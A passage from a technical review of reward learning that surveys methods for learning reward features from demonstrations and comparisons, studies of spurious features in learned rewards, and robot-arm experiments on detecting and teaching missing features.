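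Here β sets the overall variance and Λ_j is the relevance of feature j. Suppose two cells differ by 2 in a single distance. If that distance has a relevance of 1, the correlation between their rewards is 0.14, so they can have very different rewards. If its relevance is 0.01, the correlation is 0.98, so the difference has almost no effect on the learned reward.

The algorithm chooses a set of reference states, which includes every state in the demonstrations, and guesses their rewards u and the kernel's parameters θ. The kernel then interpolates a reward r for every other state. Under this reward, the algorithm calculates how probable the demonstrated actions D are if the expert follows the Boltzmann model at every step. It adjusts the guesses to maximise

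log P(D | r) + log P(u, θ)

The first term measures the fit to the demonstrations, and the second favours reward functions with few relevant features. The problem can have several local optima, so the algorithm sometimes has to restart from different guesses.

The main linear baseline was maximum-entropy IRL (MaxEnt), which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It models the expert in the same way as GPIRL but represents the reward as a weighted sum of features. On objectworld, Levine and colleagues supplied between 4 and 128 demonstrations of eight steps each. With 16 or more demonstrations (16 gives 128 observed actions), policies trained on GPIRL's reward did as well as policies trained on the true reward. MaxEnt and FIRL improved with more data but remained worse. FIRL assumes an optimal expert, so it learned a needlessly complicated reward that also fit the expert's mistakes.

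With 32 demonstrations, GPIRL maintained its performance as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12, which raised the number of distances from 4 to 24 by adding only irrelevant ones. MaxEnt with a sparsity penalty did better than ordinary MaxEnt but worse than GPIRL. This comparison separates the problem of irrelevant features from the problem of representing the reward better than the highway table does, because a linear learner that could discard irrelevant features still couldn't represent the reward.

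The researchers also tested each learned reward on four new random grids. A linear reward can do well on its training grid by using features that happen to pick out the right cells there, but this fails when the objects move. In a highway task where the driver slowed down near police cars, GPIRL with yes-or-no features was only modestly better than the earlier methods on the training road. Its advantage was large on new roads.

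### Deep maximum-entropy IRL

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum in MaxEnt with a neural network. In each round, the network computes a reward for every state, and the algorithm works out the corresponding policy and how often it would visit each state. It then changes the network's parameters θ in proportion to

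Σ ( μ_D(s) − μ_θ(s) ) · ∂r(s)/∂θ

where μ_D(s) counts the visits to state s in the demonstrations and μ_θ(s) is the expected number under the current reward. The reward therefore rises where the expert goes more often than the learner expects. For a linear reward, ∂r(s)/∂w is just φ(s), so the sum is the difference between the expert's and the learner's feature totals, and the method reduces to ordinary MaxEnt.

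On objectworld, the network approximated the reward much better than MaxEnt did, but it needed more demonstrations than GPIRL to reach the same regret. It also overfitted slightly more than GPIRL as the number of irrelevant colours increased. Wulfmeier and colleagues argue that robots can gather the extra demonstrations the network needs, and that GPIRL's Gaussian process becomes slow as demonstrations accumulate. The argument is weaker when a person has to give each demonstration.

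The order reversed on a second test, binaryworld, in which every cell is randomly red or blue. A cell's nine features are the colours of the three-by-three block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. If we set these rewards to 1 and −1, the best linear fit over all 512 colour patterns falls by 0.11 with each blue cell and accounts for only about 5% of the variation. The fitted reward is highest for a block with no blue cells, whose true reward is 0.

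Logical combinations are a poor fit too, because changing any one cell can turn a reward of 1 into −1, so each combination has to specify the whole pattern. Choi and Kim's method did comparatively badly here. GPIRL also did badly, because it assumes that patterns differing in one cell have similar rewards. Its rewards were accurate for some patterns in its data but inaccurate for patterns outside the data.

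A network can instead add up the blue cells and apply a function to the total k. With h(x) = max(0, x), the standard building block of the networks in this experiment, the exact reward is

r(k) = h(k − 3) − 3h(k − 4) + 3h(k − 5) − h(k − 6)

This takes only four hidden units. Wulfmeier and colleagues report that their network reconstructed the reward with high accuracy from 128 demonstrations. GPIRL needed fewer demonstrations than the network for a reward based on distances, but more for one based on a count. Whether the more flexible method needs more data therefore depends on how well its assumptions suit the reward.

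In the last experiment, the network received only a map of which object or colour is in each cell, without the distance and neighbourhood features, so it had to learn the spatial features as well as the reward. It needed more demonstrations than with the ready-made features, but its performance approached the same level as the number of demonstrations grew.

### Features from the expert's policy

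Compatible-reward IRL (CR-IRL) derives its features from the demonstrated behaviour. Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2017), in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first fit a policy π with adjustable parameters to the demonstrations. If this policy is optimal, small changes in its parameters cannot increase its value, so the gradient of the value must be zero:

Σ d(s,a) · ∇log π(a|s) · Q(s,a) = 0

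Here d(s,a) is how often the expert takes action a in state s, and Q(s,a) is the long-run value of doing so. The equation gives one linear condition on Q for each parameter. The algorithm uses standard linear algebra to find basis functions that span all the solutions. It then turns each basis function into a reward feature by subtracting the function's average over the expert's actions in each state, which is a form of potential shaping.

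A zero gradient could also mean that the expert's policy is the worst one nearby. The last step therefore uses second derivatives to pick a combination of features for which the value drops steeply when the policy changes. The algorithm never has to solve a reinforcement learning problem, and it doesn't need the transition probabilities.

One test used a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the controller keeps a number s near zero by choosing a correction a. The linear baseline used either the features s² and a² or the features |s| and |a|. With 20 demonstrations, training on the CR-IRL reward brought the policy closer to the expert's than training on either linear reward, and did so faster. It also did better than training on the true reward.

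The true reward in such a problem is quadratic, so the features s² and a² can represent it exactly, and CR-IRL's advantage over that baseline can't come from a lower approximation error. CR-IRL's reward for each action already reflects the action's long-run consequences, which makes learning easier. Learning was also faster with the CR-IRL reward than with the true one in a taxi simulation with 100 demonstrations and in a task of driving a car up a hill with 20 demonstrations. But Metelli and colleagues measured learning speed in the original environment, and a reward that includes long-run consequences can be wrong when the environment changes, as in the example of the book on the desk.

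### Features from earlier tasks

A learner can also learn features before it sees any demonstrations. BASIS, which Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022) present in *Basis for Intentions*, begins with ordinary reinforcement learning on several tasks whose rewards it can observe. A neural network learns features φ such that a weighted sum w·φ predicts the reward in each task, with different weights w for each one. It also learns successor features ψ, which are the feature expectations after each action. When demonstrations of a new task arrive, BASIS keeps φ, looks for new weights, and adjusts ψ to match the demonstrated behaviour.

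In one test, the agent first learned to pick red, orange and green fruit as three separate tasks. The demonstrator then showed an 80% preference for red fruit and a 20% preference for orange. BASIS predicted the true reward better after 100 demonstrations than three other deep learning methods did after 1,000. On a simulated highway, it predicted the reward better than any of them after a single demonstration.

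BASIS's behaviour was less accurate than its reward predictions. In the fruit task, its policy after 10,000 demonstrations still earned 15 less than the expert's total of 40. This was the best result of any method, and BASIS matched the other methods' final performance with less than a third as many demonstrations.

Some of the improvement came from the successor features rather than the earlier tasks. Without pretraining, the same architecture matched or beat the three competing methods in the fruit and highway tests, though it did poorly on a more complex roundabout. Abdulhai and colleagues did not compare BASIS with a linear reward on hand-made features. For the fruit task, an obvious choice would be three features, one counting each colour of fruit. Without that comparison, the experiment does not show whether pretraining is better than a short list of features chosen by a designer.

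### Reward programs

In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the reward as a computer program. The model receives expert demonstrations and states from random behaviour, and writes a first set of programs. A score measures how well each program assigns high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to the others. The language model then receives one of the better programs and states on which that program did badly, and writes a revised version. The search keeps the best programs and repeats this up to 100 times. If necessary, a policy trained on the best program supplies new counterexamples.

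One of the resulting programs reads an instruction such as "go to the red ball" and finds matching objects on a grid. It gives a reward of 100 if a match is directly in front of the agent and 1/(1 + d) otherwise, where d is the distance to the nearest match. The program thus builds the distance feature that a designer would otherwise have supplied.

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 levels of BabyAI, a set of grid puzzles with written instructions. The comparison method, GAIL, trains a neural network to distinguish the expert's states from the learner's and uses its output as a reward. GAIL had 2,000 demonstrations per level, compared with eight for GRACE. The numbers are the success rates of policies trained on each reward, and the last two levels were new.

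| Level | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Open a door at a given location | 39% | 40% | 100% |
| Open any door of a given kind | 30% | 18% | 22% |
| Open the door that matches the key | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Sort two balls by colour | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GRACE could beat the true reward because the true reward is given only for success, while a program can also reward progress. On the level with the matching key it did much worse, although the researchers report that its programs perfectly separated held-out expert states from other states on every level. As with Mirage, results on the test states did not predict how the reward would perform once a policy optimised it.

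The search also produced programs with errors that the demonstrations did not expose. For the level with two doors, GRACE's programs often did not account for the order in which the agent opened the doors. Sapora and colleagues say that a demonstration of the wrong order would easily fix this.

GRACE did less well with long lists of numbers. In a simulated task with a humanoid robot, policies trained on its programs scored about 5,800 with one language model and 5,900 with the other, while GAIL scored 6,500 with 200 demonstrations. The two language models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder-30B, are old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

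### What the designer still supplies

All of these methods replace a list of reward features with some other assumption.

| Method | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|
| FIRL | Simple features to combine |
| GPIRL | Features and a kernel |
| Deep maximum-entropy IRL | Features or a map, and a network architecture |
| CR-IRL | A family of policies |
| BASIS | Earlier tasks with known rewards, and a simulator |
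| GRACE | A readable description of the state, and a pretrained language model |

FIRL and GPIRL can only combine the features they receive, so neither could construct the distance to colour 2 in objectworld when it was missing. A network that takes a map as input can construct this distance, but only within a range set by its architecture. Two layers of three-by-three filters combine information from at most two cells away in each direction, so more distant objects can affect a cell's reward only if other layers extend that range.

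CR-IRL needs no reward features, but its family of policies plays a similar role. The most flexible family has a separate parameter for every independent action probability. If every action has nonzero probability, the gradient condition allows only value functions that give all actions in a state the same value. Subtracting the average reduces these functions to zero, so no reward features remain. The method can therefore learn something only if the designer restricts the policies. In the taxi test, the policy depended on the locations of the taxi, the passenger and the destination, and on whether the passenger was on board, which are also the quantities that matter for the reward.

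BASIS's feature list is fixed once pretraining ends. In the fruit test, a reward that values red and orange fruit in some proportion is a weighted sum of the rewards from the earlier tasks, so it is realizable if pretraining succeeds. If no earlier task involved laptops, pretraining would not have trained the network to represent the distance to a laptop. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to design earlier tasks that are relevant to the demonstrations.

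GRACE received the BabyAI grid as a table listing the type and colour of the object in each cell, while the GAIL reward model had to work from images. Part of the difference in the number of demonstrations may therefore come from the input. The language model could also have seen code for the public levels during its training, so Sapora and colleagues designed three new levels to check this. No method could solve the ball-sorting level, and on the level that required placing an object between two others, GRACE and the true reward both reached 9%. Only the matching-key level could show a clear difference, and GRACE's success rate on it was less than half that of the true reward. On the 17 public levels, GRACE equalled or beat the true reward 14 times. One informative level is too few to tell whether familiarity with the public levels explains this contrast.

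### Rewards written by experimenters

The size of the advantage over a linear reward depends on the reward the experimenters chose. Levine and colleagues say they deliberately picked tasks that are hard for linear methods, and they expect MaxEnt to do about as well as GPIRL when the designer already has good features. Objectworld shows how much worse a linear reward can do when two conditions interact, but not how often people's preferences have this form.

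The experimenters also gave the learner the information it needed, since they computed the true reward in objectworld and binaryworld from the same features that it received. Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that features learned from the map could not have outperformed the supplied features, and they expect learned features to matter more for real images, where hand-made features discard information. The simulations therefore test whether an algorithm can combine its inputs correctly, but not what happens when the designer has overlooked something and no sensor measures it.

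Most of the demonstrations also came from simulated experts. For GPIRL, these experts followed the same Boltzmann model that the algorithm assumes, so its model of behaviour was guaranteed to be correct. Levine and colleagues also collected demonstrations from people on the simulated highway. GPIRL performed about as well with these as with the artificial ones, which suggests that the model works despite ordinary human mistakes. But the people were demonstrating a rule the researchers had chosen, to drive fast except near police cars, rather than their own driving preferences.

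## Simulations: flexible reward models that rely on the wrong features

A neural network that takes in every available measurement can usually represent the true reward, but it can also represent many other rewards that fit the training data almost as well. Some of these depend on spurious features, which correlate with the true reward in the training data but are not part of that reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem for rewards learned from comparisons.

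### Three simulated tasks

Their first task is Reacher, in which a two-joint arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task's built-in reward function served as the true reward. The researchers recorded 324 trajectories from an expert policy that took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time. They used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each pair, which gave 52,326 comparisons. The reward model was a neural network with two hidden layers, and its inputs contained everything needed to compute the true reward.

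They tested the model on 1,770 comparisons between other trajectories, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The policies failed because the learned reward was wrong, not because reinforcement learning did not raise it. In every task, the learned reward gave a higher total to the failing policy than to the successful one, for example 45.0 against 3.4 in Reacher.

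More comparisons helped substantially only in Feeding, where the success rate rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with all of them. Over the same range, the rate in Reacher rose from 4% to 10%, and in Itch Scratching it never exceeded about 1%.

### A signed distance

The true reward in Feeding falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth. The model's inputs include the signed difference in position along each axis. Let x be this difference in centimeters along the front-to-back axis, with negative values in front of the face. Ignoring the other directions, the correct reward is −|x|. In front of the face, −|x| equals x, so a learned reward of x is correct there and at the mouth, where both are 0. But 20 cm behind the mouth, the correct reward is −20 and the learned one is +20.

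Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, so the data contained too few positions behind the patient's head to rule out the wrong reward. The model learned the signed version, and the resulting policy moved the spoon towards the back of the head. The model could have represented the unsigned version, since a small network can compute −|x| exactly as −h(x) − h(−x), with h(x) = max(0, x).

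In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. The true reward doesn't depend on rotation speed, but fast states in the training data had slightly higher rewards, so the learned reward rose slightly with speed. This had little effect at the speeds in the training data, but a spinning arm moves much faster, and at those speeds even a slight increase in reward with speed adds up to more than the reward for reaching the target.

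### Why held-out accuracy misses the error

The test trajectories came from the same mixture of expert and random behaviour as the training data, so the same correlations held in both. A reward that relies on the wrong feature can do well on such a test. Suppose the true reward depends on one feature and the learned reward on another. If the differences between trajectories in these features are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the two rewards agree on a fraction 1 − arccos(ρ)/π of comparisons. For ρ = 0.99, this is 95.5%, even though the learned reward ignores the only feature that matters. If a policy increases the wrong feature alone, the correlation breaks, and a higher learned reward no longer means a higher true reward.

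Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe the same difficulty in terms of causal inference. No number of observed comparisons can separate the effects of two features that are perfectly correlated in the data, and separating the effects of strongly correlated features takes a lot of data. In ordinary linear regression with two features, a correlation of 0.99 multiplies the number of examples needed for a given precision by about 50.

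Later work has found that accuracy is a poor guide for other reward models too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that, for language models, benchmark responses can differ from those the policy produces during training. In experiments in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with how much the reward model improved the language model trained on it. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compared offline scores with success on a real robot for 15 combinations of reward model and task. Real-robot success had a correlation of 0.40 with scores for ranking trajectories and 0.24 with scores for detecting success, and neither was statistically significant. The offline scores did identify the one reward that was clearly broken.

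### Features, capacity and labels

Tien and colleagues then varied the set-up to find out what makes the problem worse. They first removed distractors, inputs that the true reward does not use, such as joint angles. Performance in Reacher improved almost in proportion to the number removed, but removal did not help in Feeding, because the model was misusing a relevant input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

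Larger networks did not reliably help. With all 52,326 comparisons, performance on Feeding improved steadily as the network grew, but performance on Reacher improved at first and then fell below its level with the smallest network. With small datasets, larger networks tended to do worse.

When a simulated person followed the Boltzmann model with β = 1, only about 3% of the comparison labels were wrong, but the resulting policies were far worse than with perfect labels. The reward models' test accuracy was still at least as high. One reward model with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to a worse policy than another with 98.5% that had less training data.

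EPIC distances from the true reward show how this can happen. Each pair of rows below comes from a separate experiment.

| Reward model | Distance on training data | Distance on data from policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |

In both experiments, the reward closer to the truth on the training data was further from it on the states the policy visited. Gleave and colleagues built their Mirage reward by hand to show that this was possible, whereas here it arose from ordinary training.

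Hiding relevant inputs had the largest effect. When the reward model for Feeding could not observe the food, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and only 4% of attempts succeeded. With the food visible, the success rate was 97%, well above the 60% in the main experiment, probably because the network was larger. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the robot needed this information to learn the reward but not to carry out the task. The error could be detected in advance because the EPIC distance was already 0.684 on the training data. More comparisons would not have removed it. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) confirms this in a simulation where the learner receives distorted versions of the features behind people's choices.

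In Itch Scratching, the network did not learn the true reward even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels or the distractors removed. That reward depends on a combination of several inputs, because the tool must touch a new point near the itch without pressing too hard. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a ready-made feature that recorded whether the robot had just scratched. A designer who knows the right feature can therefore still get better results by supplying it than by leaving the network to construct it.

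A flexible model sometimes succeeds. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal has to run, the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the model's inputs. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward was higher for the wrong policy. With 52,326, it ranked the policies correctly, at 816 for the policy trained on the true reward and 191 for the policy trained on the learned reward. The second policy was poor because reinforcement learning had failed to find a better one.

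### Breaking the correlation

A direct test for a spurious feature is to reverse its correlation with the reward. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulated robot that has to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each training task, the larger cube always had the same colour, and the test swapped the colours. A reward model trained on images of the picking task was right 83% of the time before the swap and 17% after it. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model relied only on colour.

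Training one model on several tasks helped because the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two, so colour no longer predicted the right choice across all tasks. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) had already applied this principle to inverse reinforcement learning by favouring relationships that hold across different sources of demonstrations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose the demonstration environments that will most reduce uncertainty about the reward, and need significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a reward that transfers.

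The cube study's own method, ReCouPLe, adds a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector. ReCouPLe then splits each trajectory's vector into a part parallel to the reason's vector and a remainder. It trains the first part to account for the preference, and one version also trains the remainder to give both trajectories the same reward. The table gives this version's accuracy on images after the colour swap.

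| Task | Trained on one task | Trained on four tasks | Four tasks with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 17% | 53% | 96% |
| Push | 61% | 87% | 100% |
| Place | 46% | 83% | 100% |
| Pull | 5% | 59% | 98% |

When the inputs were numerical measurements instead of images, adding reasons to training on four tasks raised average accuracy only from 86% to 88%. With two tasks, it raised the average from 71% to 88%. On the picking task, accuracy was 78% when a quarter of the comparisons had reasons and 82% when all of them did. But a program generated the reasons, and in the cube tasks they were always correct, which real people's explanations may not be.

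Researchers have applied similar ideas to language models. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), for example, separates what determines the reward from incidental properties such as length.

### When pruning helps

Removing irrelevant inputs is the simplest remedy, but it requires someone to know which inputs are irrelevant. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) leaves this decision to a language model. A robot carries a coffee mug past a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the state. Given an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop", the language model marks the relevant numbers. A hard mask sets the others to zero. A soft mask keeps them but penalises the reward model if its output changes when noise is added to them.

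With correct masks, both versions beat a reward model that received only the instruction. With the language model's masks, the hard version did poorly, especially with more demonstrations, probably because the masks sometimes deleted relevant inputs. The soft version still worked, and the model without masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it. On expert demonstrations with a real robot arm, the soft version's regret was lower than that of the model without masks, by 59% with correct masks and by 45% with masks from the language model.

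People can also supply the information. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), they say which features matter to them, and the learner creates extra training examples by swapping the other features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a candidate list of features and a linear reward learned from demonstrations. The robot keeps its estimates for features that the demonstrations covered well, holds the weights of apparently irrelevant ones near zero, and treats the weights of poorly covered ones as unknown. It then asks people to compare options that differ in the poorly covered features. In simulation, this method did up to 30.8% better than standard active learning when it could ask only a few questions.

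Pruning therefore helps when someone can identify the misused feature and that feature is irrelevant in every situation the robot will meet. It would not have corrected the signed distance in Feeding, and pruning the food would have caused the same failure as hiding it.

### Comparisons from the optimised policy

Tien and colleagues tried two ways to stop a policy from exploiting reward errors outside the training data, and neither worked. To keep the policy close to that data, they trained a second network to estimate how far it had strayed and subtracted a penalty from the reward. Performance got worse, apparently because the policy exploited errors in the second network too. They also ran 50 rounds in which they added comparisons involving the latest policy's trajectories and continued training. Test error remained low, but the policy still performed poorly.

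A more structured version of the second approach has worked better. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, begin with a flawed reward written by a person and learn a correction g:

r(s, a, s′) = r_written(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

In the traffic simulation, the written reward is the vehicles' average speed, and a policy that maximises this reward blocks a motorway entrance so that slower cars cannot join. Each round compares trajectories from the current policy with trajectories from a reference policy, which need not be good. If the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, the training loss keeps g close to zero. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the loss favours lowering the worse trajectory's reward over raising the better one's.

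Across four simulations, which also covered pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small grid, this method matched or beat every alternative by the end of training. Several alternatives improved at first, then got worse as more comparisons were added. The choice of comparisons and the training loss both contributed to the method's performance, since replacing the loss with the standard one made results less stable and lowered the true reward. In the insulin task, however, optimising the repaired reward for longer eventually reduced performance.

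Another way to cover the missing situations is to record failures deliberately. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three general-purpose robot reward models trained mostly on successful behaviour. The models correctly ranked 72% to 77% of pairs for picking and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools. In one video, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl, despite instructions to avoid doing so. All three models still gave high rewards because the task appeared to be progressing.

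Thiruvenkadam and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning a reward model on failures helps a real robot. In a cup-stacking task, their original reward model estimated about 50% progress before any cup had moved, because some cups were already stacked. Training on this reward reduced the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%. Across three tasks, average success was 40% with the original model and between 60% and 73% after fine-tuning on failures. Human videos and simulated failures worked nearly as well as failures recorded by guiding the arm, which were much harder to collect. Fine-tuning on ten recordings per task of a policy's own attempts improved the offline scores, but using twenty made them worse than no fine-tuning, possibly because more data also meant longer training.

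## Robot experiments: detecting and teaching missing features

In a simulation, the researcher knows the true reward and can check whether the learner's features cover it. A robot in someone's home has to detect a missing feature using only the person's demonstrations and pushes, and someone then has to supply the feature. Researchers have tested both steps with people and robot arms, usually with 12 participants per study.

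### Inferring confidence along with the weights

Suppose the owner pushes the arm away from her body, but the robot's only feature is the cup's height above the table. Her push also changes the height a little. If the robot treats every push as evidence about its weights, it will infer that she wants the cup lower or higher and change a part of the task that was already right. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposed that the robot first estimate whether any reward in its hypothesis space explains the push. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to demonstrations.

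The estimate uses the Boltzmann model's β, which measures how reliably people choose good options. Designers usually fix β in advance, but here the robot infers it. If the person's behaviour looks random under every set of weights, the inferred β is close to 0. Bobu and colleagues therefore interpret β as the robot's confidence that its features can explain what the person did.

The robot starts with a belief b(w, β), which gives a probability to every combination of weights and confidence. After a demonstration c, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

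b′(w, β) = P(c | w, β) · b(w, β) / Σ P(c | w′, β′) · b(w′, β′)

where the sum runs over all combinations of weights and confidence. P(c | w, β) is the Boltzmann probability that the person chooses path c from the alternatives when its reward is w·Φ(c), where Φ(c) is the total of each feature along the path. Doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling β, so the method fixes the length of w at 1. Otherwise, the values of β for different weights would not be comparable.

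The two paths from the coffee task show how the update works. Suppose delivery is the robot's only feature and has a weight of 1. The detour's delivery total is 0.43 and the direct path's is 0.53, so the detour looks worse. The probability that the owner picks it is 50% at β = 0.01, 27% at β = 10 and 0.004% at β = 100. When she picks it, the robot's belief moves towards low values of β. If the robot also has the laptop feature, with the two weights in their true proportion, the probability of the detour is 88% at β = 10 and almost 100% at β = 100, so the same choice moves the belief towards high values.

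This works only because the robot assumes the weight on delivery is positive. As the earlier version of this example showed, a negative weight can also explain the detour, and the robot would then be confident in it.

When β is close to 0 for all weights, every set of weights explains the input equally badly, so the robot's belief about the weights hardly changes. The designer can then have the robot stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input and carry on.

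### Demonstrations on a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-joint arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's three features were movement efficiency, distance to the table and closeness to the laptop. An exact update is impossible for a real arm, so the researchers approximated it using 19 directions for the weights, nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and 1,500 alternative paths.

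| Instruction | Feature on the robot's list? | Belief after the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | Correct weights with high confidence for 10 of 12 people |
| Keep away from your body | No | Low confidence in all weights |
| Keep away from your body, starting from another position | No | High confidence in the laptop feature for some people, low confidence for others |
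| Stay close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, correct from all 12 |

The method worked as intended in the first two rows. In the third, some people's paths happened to avoid the laptop as well as their bodies. The robot had a laptop feature that fitted those paths, so it was confident in the wrong explanation. Other people passed close to the laptop, so the robot's confidence fell when it combined all 12 demonstrations, although it still slightly favored the laptop feature.

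The last row shows the opposite error. The table feature adds up the distance to the table over the whole path, so the best path goes straight down and then stays low. Most people lowered the cup gradually because this felt more natural, so their demonstrations looked poor even though the robot had the right feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

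### A shortcut for physical corrections

A robot has to respond to a push while it is moving, and the full update is too slow for this. The shortcut judges how efficient the push was. Let u be the push and let the robot work out how it would bend the rest of the path. The robot then searches for the smallest push u* that would have changed its features by the same amount, and estimates

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

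where k is the number of dimensions of a push and λ sets how much people mind the effort. Suppose that only the downward part of a push changes the cup's height. A push of 1 downwards and 3 sideways has a squared size of 10, while a purely downward push with the same effect on height has a squared size of 1, so the difference is 9. If the sideways part is only 0.3, the difference is 0.09 and the confidence is 100 times higher. Someone who wanted the cup lower would hardly push it mostly sideways, so the first push was probably about something else.

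The robot then updates its weights by

w_new = w_old + α · p · (Φ(bent path) − Φ(old path))

where α is a step size and p is the probability that some reward in the hypothesis space explains the push. Earlier methods set p to 1 for every push. At p = 0, the robot ignores the push.

To convert β̂ into this probability, the researchers needed pushes whose purpose they knew. They asked 12 more people to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its angle while the arm followed a fixed path. They then estimated β̂ with different features removed from the robot's list, so the same push could count as explained in one run and unexplained in another. Confidence was significantly higher for explained pushes (p = 0.0017, the chance of a difference this large if there were no real effect). Unexplained pushes still changed the features on the list noticeably, so a robot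 that learned from every push would have learned something false from them.

### The user study on corrections

A third group of 12 people, 10 of them with a technical background, corrected the arm while it was learning. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants saw the path they were to teach, practised once and then did two recorded rounds with each learning method, without knowing how the methods worked. The 2018 and 2020 papers both report this study, so they are not independent confirmations.

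The main measure was the difference between the feature totals of the robot's path and those of the desired path. The papers call this regret, but it is a distance between features, not a loss of reward. A second measure was the total distance the weights moved during learning, which is longer when they go back and forth.

| Measure | Feature missing | Feature on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the desired feature totals | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
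| Distance covered by the weights | Shorter with estimated β (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is plausible, because the method stops the robot from learning the wrong thing without teaching it what the person wants.

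The researchers calibrated the method on pushes that corrected the cup's height and angle, then tested the same two kinds of correction in the user study. The study therefore does not show how well the calibration works for a preference that nobody anticipated.

### When a richer hypothesis space hides the error

The main limit that Bobu and colleagues describe is that, in a richer hypothesis space, a wrong hypothesis can still fit the input. They warn that in an expressive space "there might always be some hypothesis that explains the input", and that only large and varied data can then reveal the error.

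If a reward is linear in 20 features and their weights can be positive or negative, then for any 20 comparisons there is a set of weights that agrees with all of them, as long as the differences between the options are linearly independent. The robot may therefore need more than 20 comparisons before a contradiction can appear. A neural network that takes in the raw state can fit far more comparisons. A missing feature is therefore easiest to detect when the list of features is short, but short lists are also the most likely to be incomplete.

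A learner can fail to detect missing features even when its feature list is short. In the corridor example used to explain teaching risk, a learner that saw only cells 3 and 5 could explain the best policy perfectly, so its confidence would have been high even though it lacked three features.

### Feature traces

A robot that detects a missing feature still has to learn it. In 2021, Bobu and colleagues introduced a teaching step called Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL). When the robot's confidence in a correction falls below a threshold, it pauses and asks the person to teach it a new feature. It adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the original correction to update the weight. In 2022, Bobu and colleagues extended FERL to robots that start with no features.

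People are unreliable at assigning exact numbers to states, so the method uses feature traces instead. To give a trace, a person moves the arm from a state where the feature is high to one where it is low. To teach closeness to the laptop, she starts with the cup directly above the laptop and moves the cup away until the distance feels comfortable. She repeats this in several directions and from several heights.

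Each trace is an ordered list of states, and every pair of states in it is a comparison. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the experiments, gives 465 comparisons. A neural network φ learns from them by minimising the loss

L = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′) − λ Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)]

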